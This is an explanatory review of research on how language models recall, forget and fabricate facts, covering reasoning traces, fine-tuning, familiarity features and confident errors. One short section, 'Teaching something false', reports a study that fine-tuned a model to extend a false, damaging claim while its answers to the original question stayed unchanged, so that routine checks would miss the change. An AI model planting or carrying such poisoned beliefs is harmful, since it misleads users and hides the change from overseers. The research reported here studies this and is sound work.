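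Reasoning can also lose an answer that the model would have given directly. In *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) compared answers with and without reasoning to each question in the trivia dataset TriviaQA. For Qwen3-8B, reasoning changed 11.74% of all answers from wrong to right and 7.50% from right to wrong. It therefore fixed about a quarter of the wrong answers and lost about a seventh of the right ones. Qwen3 models from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters showed the same pattern. Some answers would probably change between two runs in the same mode, so reasoning probably didn't cause every loss. But the responses that went from right to wrong often contained phrases such as "But wait" and "Hmm, not sure". A user who saw only the final answer could easily conclude that the model had never learned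 the fact.

### Training models to reason about facts

Developers have trained reasoning models largely on mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) asked whether such models reason as well as they can when recalling facts.

They first added the words "think step-by-step" to the prompts of four models that reason by default. For GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, this raised accuracy from 60.1% to 61.2% on TriviaQA and from 30.7% to 32.0% on Natural Questions, which consists of real Google searches. The average gain across the four models was only 0.8 points, but all of them improved on both sets. On a mathematics benchmark, three of the models did slightly worse with the added words. The fourth, GPT-5.2, improved, so the contrast between facts and mathematics isn't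 entirely consistent.

Ma and Hewitt then trained GPT-OSS-20B on TriviaQA with reinforcement learning, rewarding correct final answers without supervising the content of the reasoning. The table shows the percentage of questions for which the model's extracted answer contained a correct answer. HotpotQA questions need several steps.

| GPT-OSS-20B | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | SimpleQA |
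|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60.1 | 30.7 | 25.5 | 3.5 |
| Fine-tuned on its own correct traces | 63.8 | 31.5 | 26.0 | 4.0 |
| After reinforcement learning | 70.0 | 34.9 | 27.6 | 4.1 |

The smaller gains on the other sets are better evidence of improved recall, because the model hadn't trained on questions from those sets. The gain on SimpleQA was too small to be statistically significant.

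It isn't clear that the model learned to reason better. Its average trace grew only from 94 to 107 tokens. When it answered a question it had previously missed, the correct answer often just appeared earlier in the trace. Ma and Hewitt acknowledge that the model sometimes seems to guess more accurately after brief reasoning. Yang and colleagues got large gains from reinforcement learning without any reasoning text, so much of the improvement here may also have come from changes in the probabilities the model assigns to different answers.

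Rewarding only the final answer also reinforces any false statements in a trace that ends correctly. Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, give the example of a trace in which the model places Mount Everest in Arizona, corrects itself and then answers correctly. They trained six open models in this way and used multiple-choice questions to test them on their own earlier errors. The models' rate of choosing the false statement rose by an average of 4.83 points for errors in rewarded traces, and by 0.17 points for errors on questions outside the training. The rise was almost the same whether or not the model had retracted the error. Choosing a false statement from a list doesn't mean that a model would state it unprompted, but this kind of training could make later traces less reliable as cues.

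### Recall, inference or a narrower guess

Calderon and colleagues found that in models trained to reason, a larger share of the repeated answers to the same question were correct with reasoning on. This counts against the idea that reasoning helps simply by making answers more varied, so that one of them is more likely to be right. They also think inference probably doesn't explain most of the gains, because their questions need only one step and reasoning recovered a much larger share of encoded facts than of unencoded ones.

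Narrowed guessing is harder to rule out, even with high values of k. Suppose a model never learned which of 1,000 equally likely record labels signed a certain singer. If it recalls the singer's country, genre and decade, and these leave only 20 labels, its chance of being right at least once in 100 guesses rises from about 10% to over 99%. Gekhman and colleagues chose relations with many possible answers to limit this problem, but clues like these probably narrow down a record label much more than a spouse. Separate results for each relation would show whether reasoning helps as much with spouses.

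Single answers are more informative, since a guess among 20 labels is right only 5% of the time. With reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Flash's single-try accuracy on EntityQuestions rose by about 11 points. Guessing could produce that gain only if the model often narrowed the options to a few. Calderon and colleagues use a stricter standard for knowing a fact, and a model choosing among several plausible answers will rarely meet it on all four questions.

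A model may also do better just because reasoning makes it more willing to answer. Zhao and colleagues told most of their models to answer only when sure, and counted wrong answers separately from refusals. On SimpleQA, a small amount of reasoning raised GPT-5's correct answers from 20.1% to 41.4% of all questions and lowered its wrong answers from 24.5% to 14.9%. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted therefore rose from 45% to 74%, which greater willingness to guess wouldn't explain. Gemini 2.5 Flash went from attempting 42% of the questions to attempting 71%, but its accuracy on those attempts only rose from 30% to 32%, so much of its apparent gain may come from answering more often. Reasoning gave Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B no more correct answers on SimpleQA, perhaps because they had learned too few of the facts, but it made them decline more often. This cut wrong answers from 77.1%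 to 30.0% of all questions for the 8B model and from 48.6% to 33.1% for the 14B model.

A more decisive experiment would test a model with and without reasoning on questions about events after its training, like those in *LUMOS*. Any gain from reasoning on these questions would come from inference or guessing, so researchers could subtract a similar amount from the gain on older facts to estimate how much comes from recall.

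## How fine-tuning changes which facts a model expresses

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, unlike a prompt or a reasoning trace. If a model's answer to "Who makes the Volvo B58?" changes from BMW to Volvo after further training, the training may have made an encoded fact easier to recall, changed which of two learned answers the model produces, or added a new fact.

Researchers use a different control for each possibility. To test for easier recall, they fine-tune on questions about some facts and then ask about others that the training data don't mention. Any improvement must come from what the model had already learned, or from guessing answers that are common in the training data. To test whether training only changed which answer ranks highest, they fine-tune on unrelated material and see whether the answer changes anyway. To test whether the data supplied the fact, they give the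 same fine-tuning to a model that was never trained on the fact, much as Zhong and colleagues tried their prompts on an untrained network.

In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) report a case where fine-tuning on unrelated data improved recall. They fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B on documents about invented people or little-known products, and its recall of 422 other facts rose from 87% to about 93% in the first 25 to 30 training steps. The model initially got 54 of these facts wrong, but for 47 of them it already ranked the correct answer above every other possible answer. It got those 47 wrong only because it ranked a continuation that wasn't an answer even higher. Every fact that became correct was one of the 47. The documents always put the answer straight after the relation, and the model had learned to do the same.

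### Facts learned in only one form

The held-out control works best when researchers know exactly what text a model was trained on. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, therefore invented 100,000 people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and work city. They trained a small GPT-2-style model from scratch on everyone's biography, then fine-tuned it on questions about half the people. They tested it on questions about the other half, who had appeared in its training data only in biographies.

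When each person had one biography, with the sentences always in the same order, the model memorised the text almost perfectly. Given a biography up to the start of a detail, it predicted the detail's first token more than 99% of the time. After fine-tuning, it still answered only 9.7% of the held-out questions correctly. It scored 33% on birth dates and averaged about 5% on the other five details. Always answering "New York" would score 13.7% on one of those five. A model more than five times larger, trained on the biographies 1,350 times, also failed.

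The result changed completely when the biographies varied.

| Biographies used in the first stage of training | Held-out questions answered correctly (%) |
|---|---|
| One per person, fixed sentence order | 9.7 |
| One per person, random sentence order | 4.4 |
| Same sentences in five random orders | 70 |
| Five different wordings, fixed order | 41 |
| Five different wordings, random order | 96.6 |

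Allen-Zhu and Li used probes to find out why. In the model trained on single biographies, a probe reading the internal state just after the person's name predicted the employer barely better than chance. It succeeded only at the word before the employer. The model had apparently tied the employer to everything that came earlier in the biography rather than to the name. The probe predicted birth dates better because they came straight after the name. In the model trained on five reordered versions of each biography, the probe could read all six details almost perfectly before the biography had stated any of them.

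These facts pass the test for encoding, but most of them remain dormant when the model is asked ordinary questions, even after training on the answers for 50,000 other people.

More varied text about other people did help, if it came early enough in training. Allen-Zhu and Li added another 100,000 people, whom they compare to celebrities, with five varied biographies each, and fine-tuned only on questions about these added people. Accuracy for the original people, whose text hadn't changed, rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. Adding general text from Wikipedia and books did not have this effect. Commercial models are trained on varied descriptions of many famous people, so they probably store a fact that appeared only once in their training data in a more usable form than the single-biography model did.

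### Giving a meaningless token a meaning

Wu, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, got a much better result from facts learned in a single form. They had models already trained on ordinary text memorise invented pairs of names, such as Gene Finley and Cody Ross, with a meaningless token in between. Each of five relations had its own token and 100 pairs. They then fine-tuned the models on some of the pairs with a normal question, such as "Who is Gene Finley's mother?"

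One pass over 50 pairs per relation raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's average probability of the correct answer for held-out pairs from 0.18 to 0.79 when the question used the training wording. With other wordings, it rose from 0 to 0.17. The probability did not change when the prompt contained only the first name in the pair or asked about an unrelated relation. The model had therefore learned what the token stood for, and wasn't just producing "Cody Ross" whenever it saw "Gene Finley".

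In the most striking version, the second stage used a single pair and a single question. The model had memorised 100 invented works and their authors, and after eight passes over that one example it answered correctly for all of them with the same wording and for 76% with new wordings. One example cannot contain the other 99 authors. (The scoring is generous, since an answer counts if the correct name appears anywhere in the next 50 tokens.)

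Accuracy after fine-tuning also depended on how many passes the model had made over the pairs in the first stage. After three passes, it could complete 48% of the pairs from the token, and fine-tuning on 50 pairs then gave 38% accuracy with the training question. After six, it could complete all of them, and the same fine-tuning gave 94%. Only the first stage differed, so the gap in accuracy must come from what the model had stored before fine-tuning.

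Either of two differences could explain why this worked when the single biographies failed, and neither study varied both. Wu and colleagues put each answer right after the name and the token, so the model had little else to tie it to, while most of the biography details came after several other sentences. The models in the later study had also already learned from ordinary text how questions about mothers and authors work. Access improved less in reverse. Training on reversed versions of some mother-and-child pairs raised accuracy on the other reversed pairs only from 0 to 26%.

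### Apparent forgetting

Fine-tuning can also make a fact dormant. Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan (2024) found in *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference* that a different prompt could restore abilities that models seemed to have lost, though this result concerns tasks in general, not stored facts.

In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained a model on biographies of 100,000 invented people and taught it to answer questions about them. They then trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 training steps, its accuracy on the original questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

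To find out whether the facts were gone, Zheng and colleagues briefly retrained the damaged model on half of the original questions and tested it on the other half. The model saved 150 steps into the new training got nearly all of them right after this retraining, and the model saved at the end got 96%. Retraining on one half could not have taught it the other half, so the facts had survived. The researchers call this apparent loss spurious forgetting and attribute it to a loss of "task alignment", the model's ability to apply what it knows to the task. Keeping the lowest layers of the network fixed during the new training raised accuracy on the old task from 11% to 44%, while the other methods they tried reached at most 22%.

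Palit and colleagues found that forgotten facts can come back without retraining on old material. They trained a small network on two groups of invented people, with each group's answers drawn from a different half of the answer list. They then fine-tuned it on new people whose answers all came from the second half. Recall for the first group fell to 12%, partly recovered as training continued on the new people alone, and then slowly declined.

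At the low point, the correct answer still ranked first within its own half of the list for 86% of the first group's facts. So the model had mostly kept the order of the answers within that half, but now preferred the other half. Palit and colleagues separated the two effects by splitting the change in the model's scores for each old fact a:

z_a(t) − z_a(0) = c(t) + v_a(t)

Here z_a(t) is the list of scores for the possible next tokens after t steps, c(t) is the average change for all old facts about the same attribute, and v_a(t) is the part specific to this fact. Subtracting c(t) removed the collapse and left only the slow decline.

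Their explanation is that the new answers share a region, so the network improves fastest by favouring that region for every similar question. Once it has learned the new people individually, this general preference interferes, and training partly reverses it. The changes to individual facts keep accumulating, which causes the slow decline. When the new answers came from both halves of the list, there was a steady decline but no collapse.

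The collapse also occurred in OLMo 2 1B after the small early rise. Palit and colleagues took the change in each weight matrix since the start of fine-tuning, found the single direction that accounted for the most change, and removed it. The table shows the percentage of facts recalled before and after this edit. Before fine-tuning, the model recalled 87% of the old facts.

| New facts | Training step | Old facts | Old facts, edited | New facts | New facts, edited |
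|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 28 | 77 | 3 | 1 |
| Invented people | 400 | 38 | 70 | 90 | 40 |
| Real products | 80 | 73 | 88 | 46 | 25 |
| Real products | 400 | 55 | 79 | 100 | 66 |

Removing a random direction of the same size changed nothing. The edit moves the weights partway back to their earlier values, so it is weaker evidence than retraining on half of the questions. It also undoes some of the new learning. When the unedited model had learned 66% of the product facts, it still recalled 72% of the old ones, so stopping training sooner would have achieved part of the edited model's recovery to 79%. But one direction per matrix could hardly hold the details of hundreds of separate facts, which suggests most of the restored facts were still in the weights.

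Some forgetting is a real loss of knowledge. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, argue that a model near its storage limit, typically 2 to 4 bits per weight, can learn new material only by overwriting old material. They showed this with a model of 6 million weights trained on 100 billion tokens, which could not improve its Spanish without getting worse at English. A model of the same size with much less training could improve its Spanish and keep its English, provided they also penalised changes in its predictions on text it had generated before fine-tuning. The same method, which needs no stored training data, almost eliminated forgetting in Llama 3.2 1B when they taught it a hardware design language.

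Mixing pre-training data into fine-tuning can even improve performance on the new task. Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, trained models of 150 million weights on general web text and then on a small amount of mathematics, code or instructions. Adding web text to the second stage improved the target results as much as using up to 1.87 times as much target data. In Llama 3.1 8B, similar mixing raised accuracy by up to 4.5 points on a web navigation task and by up to 2 points on questions in Basque. Kotha and Liang suggest that the mixing reduces early instability and overfitting. None of these tests measured recall of particular facts, but they mean that a poor result after ordinary fine-tuning may reflect the training recipe more than the model.

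### The cost of new facts

If forgetting turns correct answers into wrong ones, teaching a model new facts could make it fabricate. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues tested this on Google's PaLM 2-S in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024). They first sorted facts by how the model answered questions about them before fine-tuning. They asked each question using ten prompts with different worked examples, and took one greedy answer and 16 sampled answers for each prompt.

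- Highly known: the greedy answer was always correct (24% of facts).
- Maybe known: the greedy answer was sometimes correct (23%).
- Weakly known: the greedy answer was never correct, but a sampled one sometimes was (17%).
- Unknown: none of the 170 answers was correct (36%).

They then fine-tuned the model on question sets of equal size, each drawn from one category, and tested it on held-out facts from all four. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, both when they stopped training at the best point and after 50 passes, by which time the model had learned the whole set.

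| Fine-tuned on | All test facts, best point | All test facts, 50 passes | Highly known test facts, 50 passes | Unknown test facts, 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5 | 40.0 | 98.4 | 0.7 |
| Maybe known | 43.6 | 43.2 | 97.5 | 1.3 |
| Weakly known | 39.2 | 35.4 | 73.5 | 2.2 |
| Unknown | 37.5 | 25.8 | 55.8 | 3.2 |

After the model fully learned a set of unknown facts, it got only 55.8% of the held-out "highly known" facts right, though it had answered them correctly every time before. Gekhman and colleagues treat such losses as a measure of fabrication, because a model that stops giving the right answer in this setup usually gives a wrong one instead.

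In mixed sets, the damage grew in proportion to the number of unknown facts learned. A simple formula fits the results well:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

K and U are the shares of the whole training set made up of known and unknown facts that the model has learned. If half the set is unknown and the model learns all of it, the unknown facts lower accuracy by about 4 percentage points. The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones, so stopping training early avoided nearly all the harm.

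Whatever the training set, the model almost never answered the held-out unknown facts correctly (last column of the table). The gains were mostly on facts it already gave some of the time. For example, training on maybe-known facts gave 68.2% accuracy on other maybe-known facts after 50 passes, compared with 58.8% after training on highly known ones. Fine-tuning seems to have changed which answers the model favored more than it brought out facts the model had never given before.

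Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, found the same harm in newer open models. They trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. Accuracy on held-out known facts peaked at 93%, then fell to 78% as the model learned the unknown ones. When they trained only on known facts, accuracy stayed at about 96%, so fine-tuning alone did not cause the drop. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) also reproduces the effect and cites studies that found it in long answers and in ordinary instruction data.

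The harm to known facts depends heavily on what the new facts are about. Kaplan and colleagues taught a model the countries of up to a million invented places. Some had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", made from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random codes. The model learned all of them, but at a million places, its accuracy on known facts fell by 39 points with realistic names and by at most 4 with codes. When they tested four degrees of resemblance to real names, with 10,000 places, the loss rose steadily with resemblance, from 2.1 to 10.3 points.

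They explain this with a simple model of memory. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece also changes the score of each possible country y for a real city such as Milan, by

η ⟨u_y, u_a − ū⟩ × ρ.

Here η is the learning rate, and the term in angle brackets measures how strongly the new fact (with answer a, Greece) pushes towards y. ρ is the overlap between the network's internal representations of the two names. A random code overlaps little with Milan, so it does little harm. In this simplified picture, the link between Milan and Italy remains stored, and the model gives the wrong country when Greece's score exceeds Italy's.

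Another explanation is that the model learns to answer questions even when it doesn't know the answer. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites evidence that fine-tuned models answer unfamiliar questions in the style of the unfamiliar examples they trained on. The random codes were just as unfamiliar but did little damage, which is evidence against this explanation for lost facts. It could still explain what a model says about things it never learned, which Kaplan and colleagues did not measure.

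Two methods prevented most of the loss in accuracy on known facts. One penalises the model for moving away from the output probabilities it had after a single pass over known facts. This cut the loss from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned nearly all the new facts. The other updates only the attention layers, which preserves the old facts but stops the model from learning new ones. In a more realistic test with general instructions, ordinary fine-tuning left accuracy on known facts only 2.6 points below its starting level, but 7.4 points below its peak.

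Kaplan and colleagues acknowledge that some of the lost facts may still be stored. The product facts in Palit and colleagues' experiment are very similar to the unknown facts in these studies, and the model gave many of the old answers again once its weights were edited. So some of the fabrication that new facts cause probably happens because the model fails to recall old ones.

### Teaching something false

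Wu and colleagues also taught a false and damaging claim to a model that had memorised 100 mother-and-child pairs. They fine-tuned it on statements about 50 of the pairs that included the claim, which was about how the mother treated the child. The model extended the claim to the other 50 pairs but still named the mother correctly when asked, so checking only the original question would not have revealed the change.

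The model retained the original answer, but that answer and the false claim could both be true of the same two people. Teaching the model that Gene Finley has a different mother would be a harder test. The results on apparent forgetting suggest that the model might then give the new answer without losing the old one. To find out, researchers would have to look for the old answer using other prompts, and after retraining the model on other pairs.

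### Reasoning back to the earlier model

When a fine-tuned model correctly answers a question from its fine-tuning data, the answer alone is almost no evidence of what the model knew before. How quickly it learned the answer is a better clue. In the experiments by Gekhman and colleagues, the model had learned most of the known examples but only a small fraction of the unknown ones by the best stopping point. This difference is between groups of examples, so it cannot establish whether the model already knew a particular fact.

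A model that fails to state a fact after fine-tuning may still have stored it. Calderon and colleagues see recall failures as a reason to work on training methods that come after pretraining. The single-biography results show that these methods may fail too, if the model stored the fact in a form that ordinary questions can't bring out. The unknown facts in PaLM 2-S may be stored this way, or the model may never have learned them. Questions alone can't show which is true, but having the model continue a passage that stops just before the answer might.

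Success on held-out facts is much stronger evidence, if the answers are hard to guess. The invented birth dates had 67,200 possible values, so even 33% accuracy on people outside the fine-tuning data means the model had stored many of them. This does not show that a user could have got those dates from the earlier model with a better prompt. Wu and colleagues' models could reliably complete the memorised pairs before their second stage of training, but only when the prompt contained the meaningless token.

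## How the same weights give true and invented answers

A prompt that gets a model to answer a question it used to miss may bring out a learned fact. It may also produce a fabrication, which is a specific, plausible answer that is false or has no basis in what the model learned. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model. Given the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" without the usual chat format, the model continued with "Pickleball" and a short description of the game. In chat format, it replied that it could find no record of a sports figure with that name.

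In ordinary text, the phrase "plays the sport of" is almost always followed by the name of a sport. The model always has a most likely continuation, however little it has learned about the person's name. After "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", that continuation is "basketball", because the training text linked the two. After Batkin's name, the model falls back on sports that fit the sentence. Either way, the reader sees a sport stated in the same way.

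Developers can train a model to decline such questions, but most tests give it no credit for declining. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that both training and grading reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. Suppose a test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while declining earns nothing. If the test deducted a point for a wrong answer, guessing would raise the average score only when the guess was more likely right than wrong.

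### Wrong answers to questions the model can answer

Models also give false answers to questions they normally get right. Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, call an error HK- if the model lacks the knowledge and HK+ if it has the knowledge but answers wrongly anyway. (H stands for hallucination, another word for fabrication, and K for knowledge.)

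The researchers tested Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B on TriviaQA and Natural Questions. They gave each model three worked examples and had it answer every question six times, once with greedy decoding and five times at a temperature of 0.5. They counted a fact as known if all six answers were correct and as unknown if none were, and left out the cases in between, which were 3 to 5% of the questions. *HACK*, a follow-up by Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), reports that Llama got all six answers right for 66% of the questions in TriviaQA and 31% of those in Natural Questions.

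The researchers then asked the known questions again with four kinds of altered prompt.

- Truthful: an instruction to be entirely factual and precise, in ten wordings.
- Persona: a request for help with very hard questions, written in the voices of ten different characters.
- Alice-Bob: a story, with typing errors, about a weak student called Bob who only needs to pass a test.
- Snowballing: three worked examples with wrong answers, such as "Helium" for the element with the symbol H.

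The table shows how often the models gave a wrong answer to a question they had answered correctly all six times, as a percentage of those questions.

| Model and questions | Truthful | Persona | Alice-Bob | Snowballing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, TriviaQA | 4.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 | 15.9 |
| Llama, TriviaQA | 5.3 | 4.9 | 6.2 | 10.6 |
| Mistral, TriviaQA | 4.9 | 5.9 | 6.4 | 18.3 |
| Gemma, Natural Questions | 8.2 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 23.5 |
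| Llama, Natural Questions | 11.9 | 12.6 | 13.9 | 15.7 |
| Mistral, Natural Questions | 9.7 | 12.5 | 12.3 | 21.8 |

For example, Llama normally answered that the national animal of Greenland is the polar bear. When the prompt included an instruction to be truthful and meticulously accurate, and a worked example about who wrote *To Kill a Mockingbird*, it answered "Arctic fox". The fox is a plausible guess for an Arctic country, and nothing in the prompt suggested it.

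The first three kinds of prompt had only one worked example, while the knowledge test had three. Some of these errors may therefore come from having fewer examples rather than from the new wording. The errors aren't limited to strange prompts, though. *HACK* added a set of realistic prompts, which human raters judged neutral, and the models still got 3.7 to 10.6% of the known questions wrong.

Simhi and colleagues next tried to correct the errors by instructing the models to be factual and precise despite any problems in the text. This corrected 9 to 51% of HK+ errors, depending on the model and prompt, but at most 3.2% of HK- errors. They conclude that prompting alone cannot fix HK- errors.

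The gap is wide partly because of how they chose the questions. The models had answered every HK+ question correctly six times under another prompt, so almost any change to the prompt might bring back some of the answers. The truthful prompts already included an instruction to answer factually, and adding a second one still corrected 17 to 34% of the errors made under them. A control with an irrelevant extra sentence would show how much the content of the instruction matters.

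An HK- label also doesn't prove that the model never learned the fact. Suppose the correct answer is a single token with probability 0.1 and the only alternative has probability 0.9. At a temperature of 0.5, the correct answer's probability drops to about 0.012, so all six answers would be wrong about 94% of the time. Simhi and colleagues would then count the fact as unknown, although ordinary sampling would produce the correct answer one time in ten. Many HK- facts could therefore be dormant, and a passage test might bring them out.

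*HACK* offers a different check, using a method called steering. The researchers averaged a model's internal states over correct answers and over errors, then added the difference between the two averages to the model's states while it answered new questions. This corrected 13 to 21% of HK+ errors on TriviaQA and 5 to 7% of HK- errors. The same adjustment applied to every question in a test, so it could hardly have contained the individual answers. The corrected HK- answers may have been dormant facts or lucky guesses.

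### Errors made with confidence

Discarding uncertain answers would remove all fabrications only if models were always unsure when they fabricated. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) looked for HK+ errors that models made with high certainty. They measured certainty by the probability of the answer's first token, by how far that probability exceeded the next most likely token's, and by semantic entropy, which is low when repeated answers all mean the same thing. For each measure, they chose the threshold that best separated correct answers from errors.

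With the neutral prompts in *HACK*, 9 to 43% of HK+ errors met the threshold for certainty, depending on the model, the questions and the measure. Training a model to follow instructions seemed to make such confident errors more common. About 20% of Mistral's errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5, while about 20% of the instruction-trained version's errors had a probability of at least 0.9.

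The confident errors also tended to recur on the same questions. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* compared the Alice-Bob prompt with one written in the voice of a child asking for help with a school project. For Llama on TriviaQA, 27% of the questions with a confident error under at least one prompt had one under both. For random error sets of the same size, the overlap was 3.6%, so confident errors are clearly not just random noise. Some extra overlap is expected because a question that produces a high probability under one prompt will often do so under a similar one. The overlap is also measured by question, so the model may have given a different wrong answer each time.

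In *HACK*, methods that reject uncertain answers did well on errors in general but much worse on errors the model made confidently. The drop was smaller for probes of the model's internal states, perhaps because they can detect signs of an error that the output probabilities don't reflect.

### When a name is familiar but the fact is missing

Interpretability researchers, who study the computations inside networks, have proposed a mechanism for some fabrications. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal state into a small number of active features. In Google's Gemma 2 models, they found some features that were active mainly on familiar names and others mainly on unfamiliar ones. "Michael Jordan" activated the first kind, while the misspelling "Michael Joordan" activated the second. The same features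 distinguished familiar from unfamiliar names of basketball players, films, cities and songs.

Ferrando and colleagues then changed the strength of these features while a chat model answered 100 questions about unknown entities. Strengthening the unfamiliar-name feature in the smallest model, Gemma 2 2B, made it refuse almost every question. Removing that feature's direction from the weights greatly reduced refusals. Strengthening the familiar-name feature reduced them only slightly, but it led the model to invent details about Wilson Brown, a basketball player who doesn't exist. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

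The features may also affect recall. Strengthening the unfamiliar-name feature reduced attention to a name in later parts of the network, including parts that normally extract facts about it. A model that wrongly treats a name as unfamiliar might therefore have more trouble recalling facts it has learned.

Lindsey and colleagues found a similar arrangement in Claude 3.5 Haiku. A group of "can't answer" features seems to be active by default in any chat. When the model is asked about Michael Jordan, features for known names and known answers suppress this default, and the model answers. Batkin's name doesn't activate those features enough, so the model declines. When the researchers artificially activated the known-name and known-answer features, the model named a seemingly random sport for Batkin, such as chess.

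Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) explains how this could go wrong without any interference. If a model recognises a name but lacks the requested fact, the name may still switch off the default refusal, and the model then makes up an answer. Lindsey and colleagues think this happened when they asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, and the model named a famous image recognition paper he didn't write. Some of the known-name features were weakly active, and suppressing them eventually produced a refusal. When asked about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, the model declined without any intervention.

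The Karpathy case is consistent with the proposed mechanism but doesn't prove that the model lacked the fact, since another prompt might have brought out a paper Karpathy did write. Lindsey and colleagues also report results that don't fit the mechanism neatly. Activating the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make the model refuse the question about Jordan, and most of the interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity. Their method gave satisfying explanations for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successful cases.

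Some models refuse by default, but the small model Qwen3-1.7B seems to answer by default. Kazei (2026) asked it 784 questions in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*. It answered 30% correctly and 51% wrongly, and refused 19%. All 147 refusals were on questions about events after its training, even though it got two thirds of the questions about obscure older facts wrong. Kazei found features linked to refusal but none that marked a fabrication. A mention of a recent year seems to trigger most of the model's refusals.

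Kazei then steered the model away from refusing on 30 questions it had refused. At the strongest setting, 77% of its responses became wrong answers and very few became correct ones. Kazei concludes that suppressing refusal does not bring out latent knowledge. This test could hardly have found any, though, because the refused questions were about events that the model probably never saw in training. It would be more informative to suppress refusals on older facts that the model can complete in a passage. (Letting models answer "unsure" did hide some correct answers in the experiments by Tao and colleagues.)

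Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, tested twelve newer models on 1,200 real Polish people and cities and 240 invented ones. Probes could separate real names from invented ones in all four model families, but only one model, Gemma-4-12B, tended to refuse to answer. Steering it towards unfamiliarity raised refusals about well-known names from 24% to 100%, and steering it towards familiarity lowered refusals about unknown names from 73% to 0%. Qwen3-14B had a similar internal signal but answered confidently anyway, and only 16% of its answers were correct even for the 10% of names with the most page views. So a model can have an internal signal that a name is unfamiliar without having learned to decline.

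In Gemma-4 and Qwen3, the signal also barely varied with how popular the real names were. Such a signal might help a model decline questions about invented people, but it would be less useful for obscure real people, since the model may have learned only a few facts about them.

### From a specific detail to a stored fact

When a new prompt produces a precise date or an unusual name, that doesn't by itself show that the model already knew it, because the same weights can also produce invented details.

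1. The prompt produced a specific detail.
2. The detail is true.
3. The model did not take it from the prompt or infer it from other facts.
4. A model that produces a true detail in this way must have learned it.

Specificity alone doesn't support this argument, though people who make it often state only that premise. "Pickleball" is specific, and so is "Arctic fox", which came from a model that usually gave the right answer. Asking for more detail doesn't help, because the model can produce the detail the same way it produced the answer.

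Someone can establish the second premise by looking the answer up. The third depends on the clues in the prompt and on what the model can infer. Even if both hold, a lucky guess can make the fourth premise false. If a Michael Batkin does play pickleball, the model's answer was true of him, but the model still hadn't learned it. Ferrando and colleagues counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and they acknowledge that some of those answers could have been guesses.

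The strength of the argument depends on how easy the answer is to guess. Suppose a new prompt makes a model answer questions it used to decline, and let k be the share of those answers it has learned. Assume that it gets all of these right and guesses the rest correctly with probability g. The chance that it had learned a particular correct answer is

P(learned | correct) = k / (k + (1 − k) g).

If k is 0.1 and the question is about someone's sport, g might be 0.2, and the chance is about 36%. If the question asks for an unusual full name and g is 0.001, the chance is about 99%. Before anyone checks the answer, the chance is still 10%, because this model always gives a specific answer.

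### Checking an answer

Asking the same question in several ways catches many guesses, because a guess often changes with the wording. But six matching answers to one prompt at a low temperature may just repeat the model's most likely guess, and some confident errors survive a change of prompt. Differing answers don't prove that the model lacks the knowledge either, as the Greenland example shows. Asking a different model helps catch some errors. When Simhi and colleagues took questions that two models could both answer, the overlap between their HK+ errors was only 10 to 36%. But models trained on similar text can still share a misconception.

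Language models readily answer questions about made-up entities, even though they have nothing to recall. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, wrote 3,000 such questions covering 15 relations and tested four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The right response was always to decline, but models placed the invented star Bolo-03459 in Scorpius and the invented Tedoso Hall in the United States, and named "Golan Vekstein" as head of the invented company Dalete Systems.

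The models fabricated more on some relations than on others. Lu and colleagues measured how well one simple formula could turn the internal representation s of any subject into that of its answer, o:

o ≈ W s + b,

where the matrix W and the vector b are the same for every subject of that relation. The formula works well for a star's constellation and less well for a company's chief executive. The better it worked, the more often the models invented an answer instead of declining, with correlations of 0.58 to 0.84. For real subjects, the models' answers to the same kinds of question were also more often correct. Lu and colleagues suggest that a shared pattern of this kind could help a model learn true answers and also let it produce a plausible one for a subject it has never met. The evidence is correlational, and relations with only a few common answers may simply be easier to guess.

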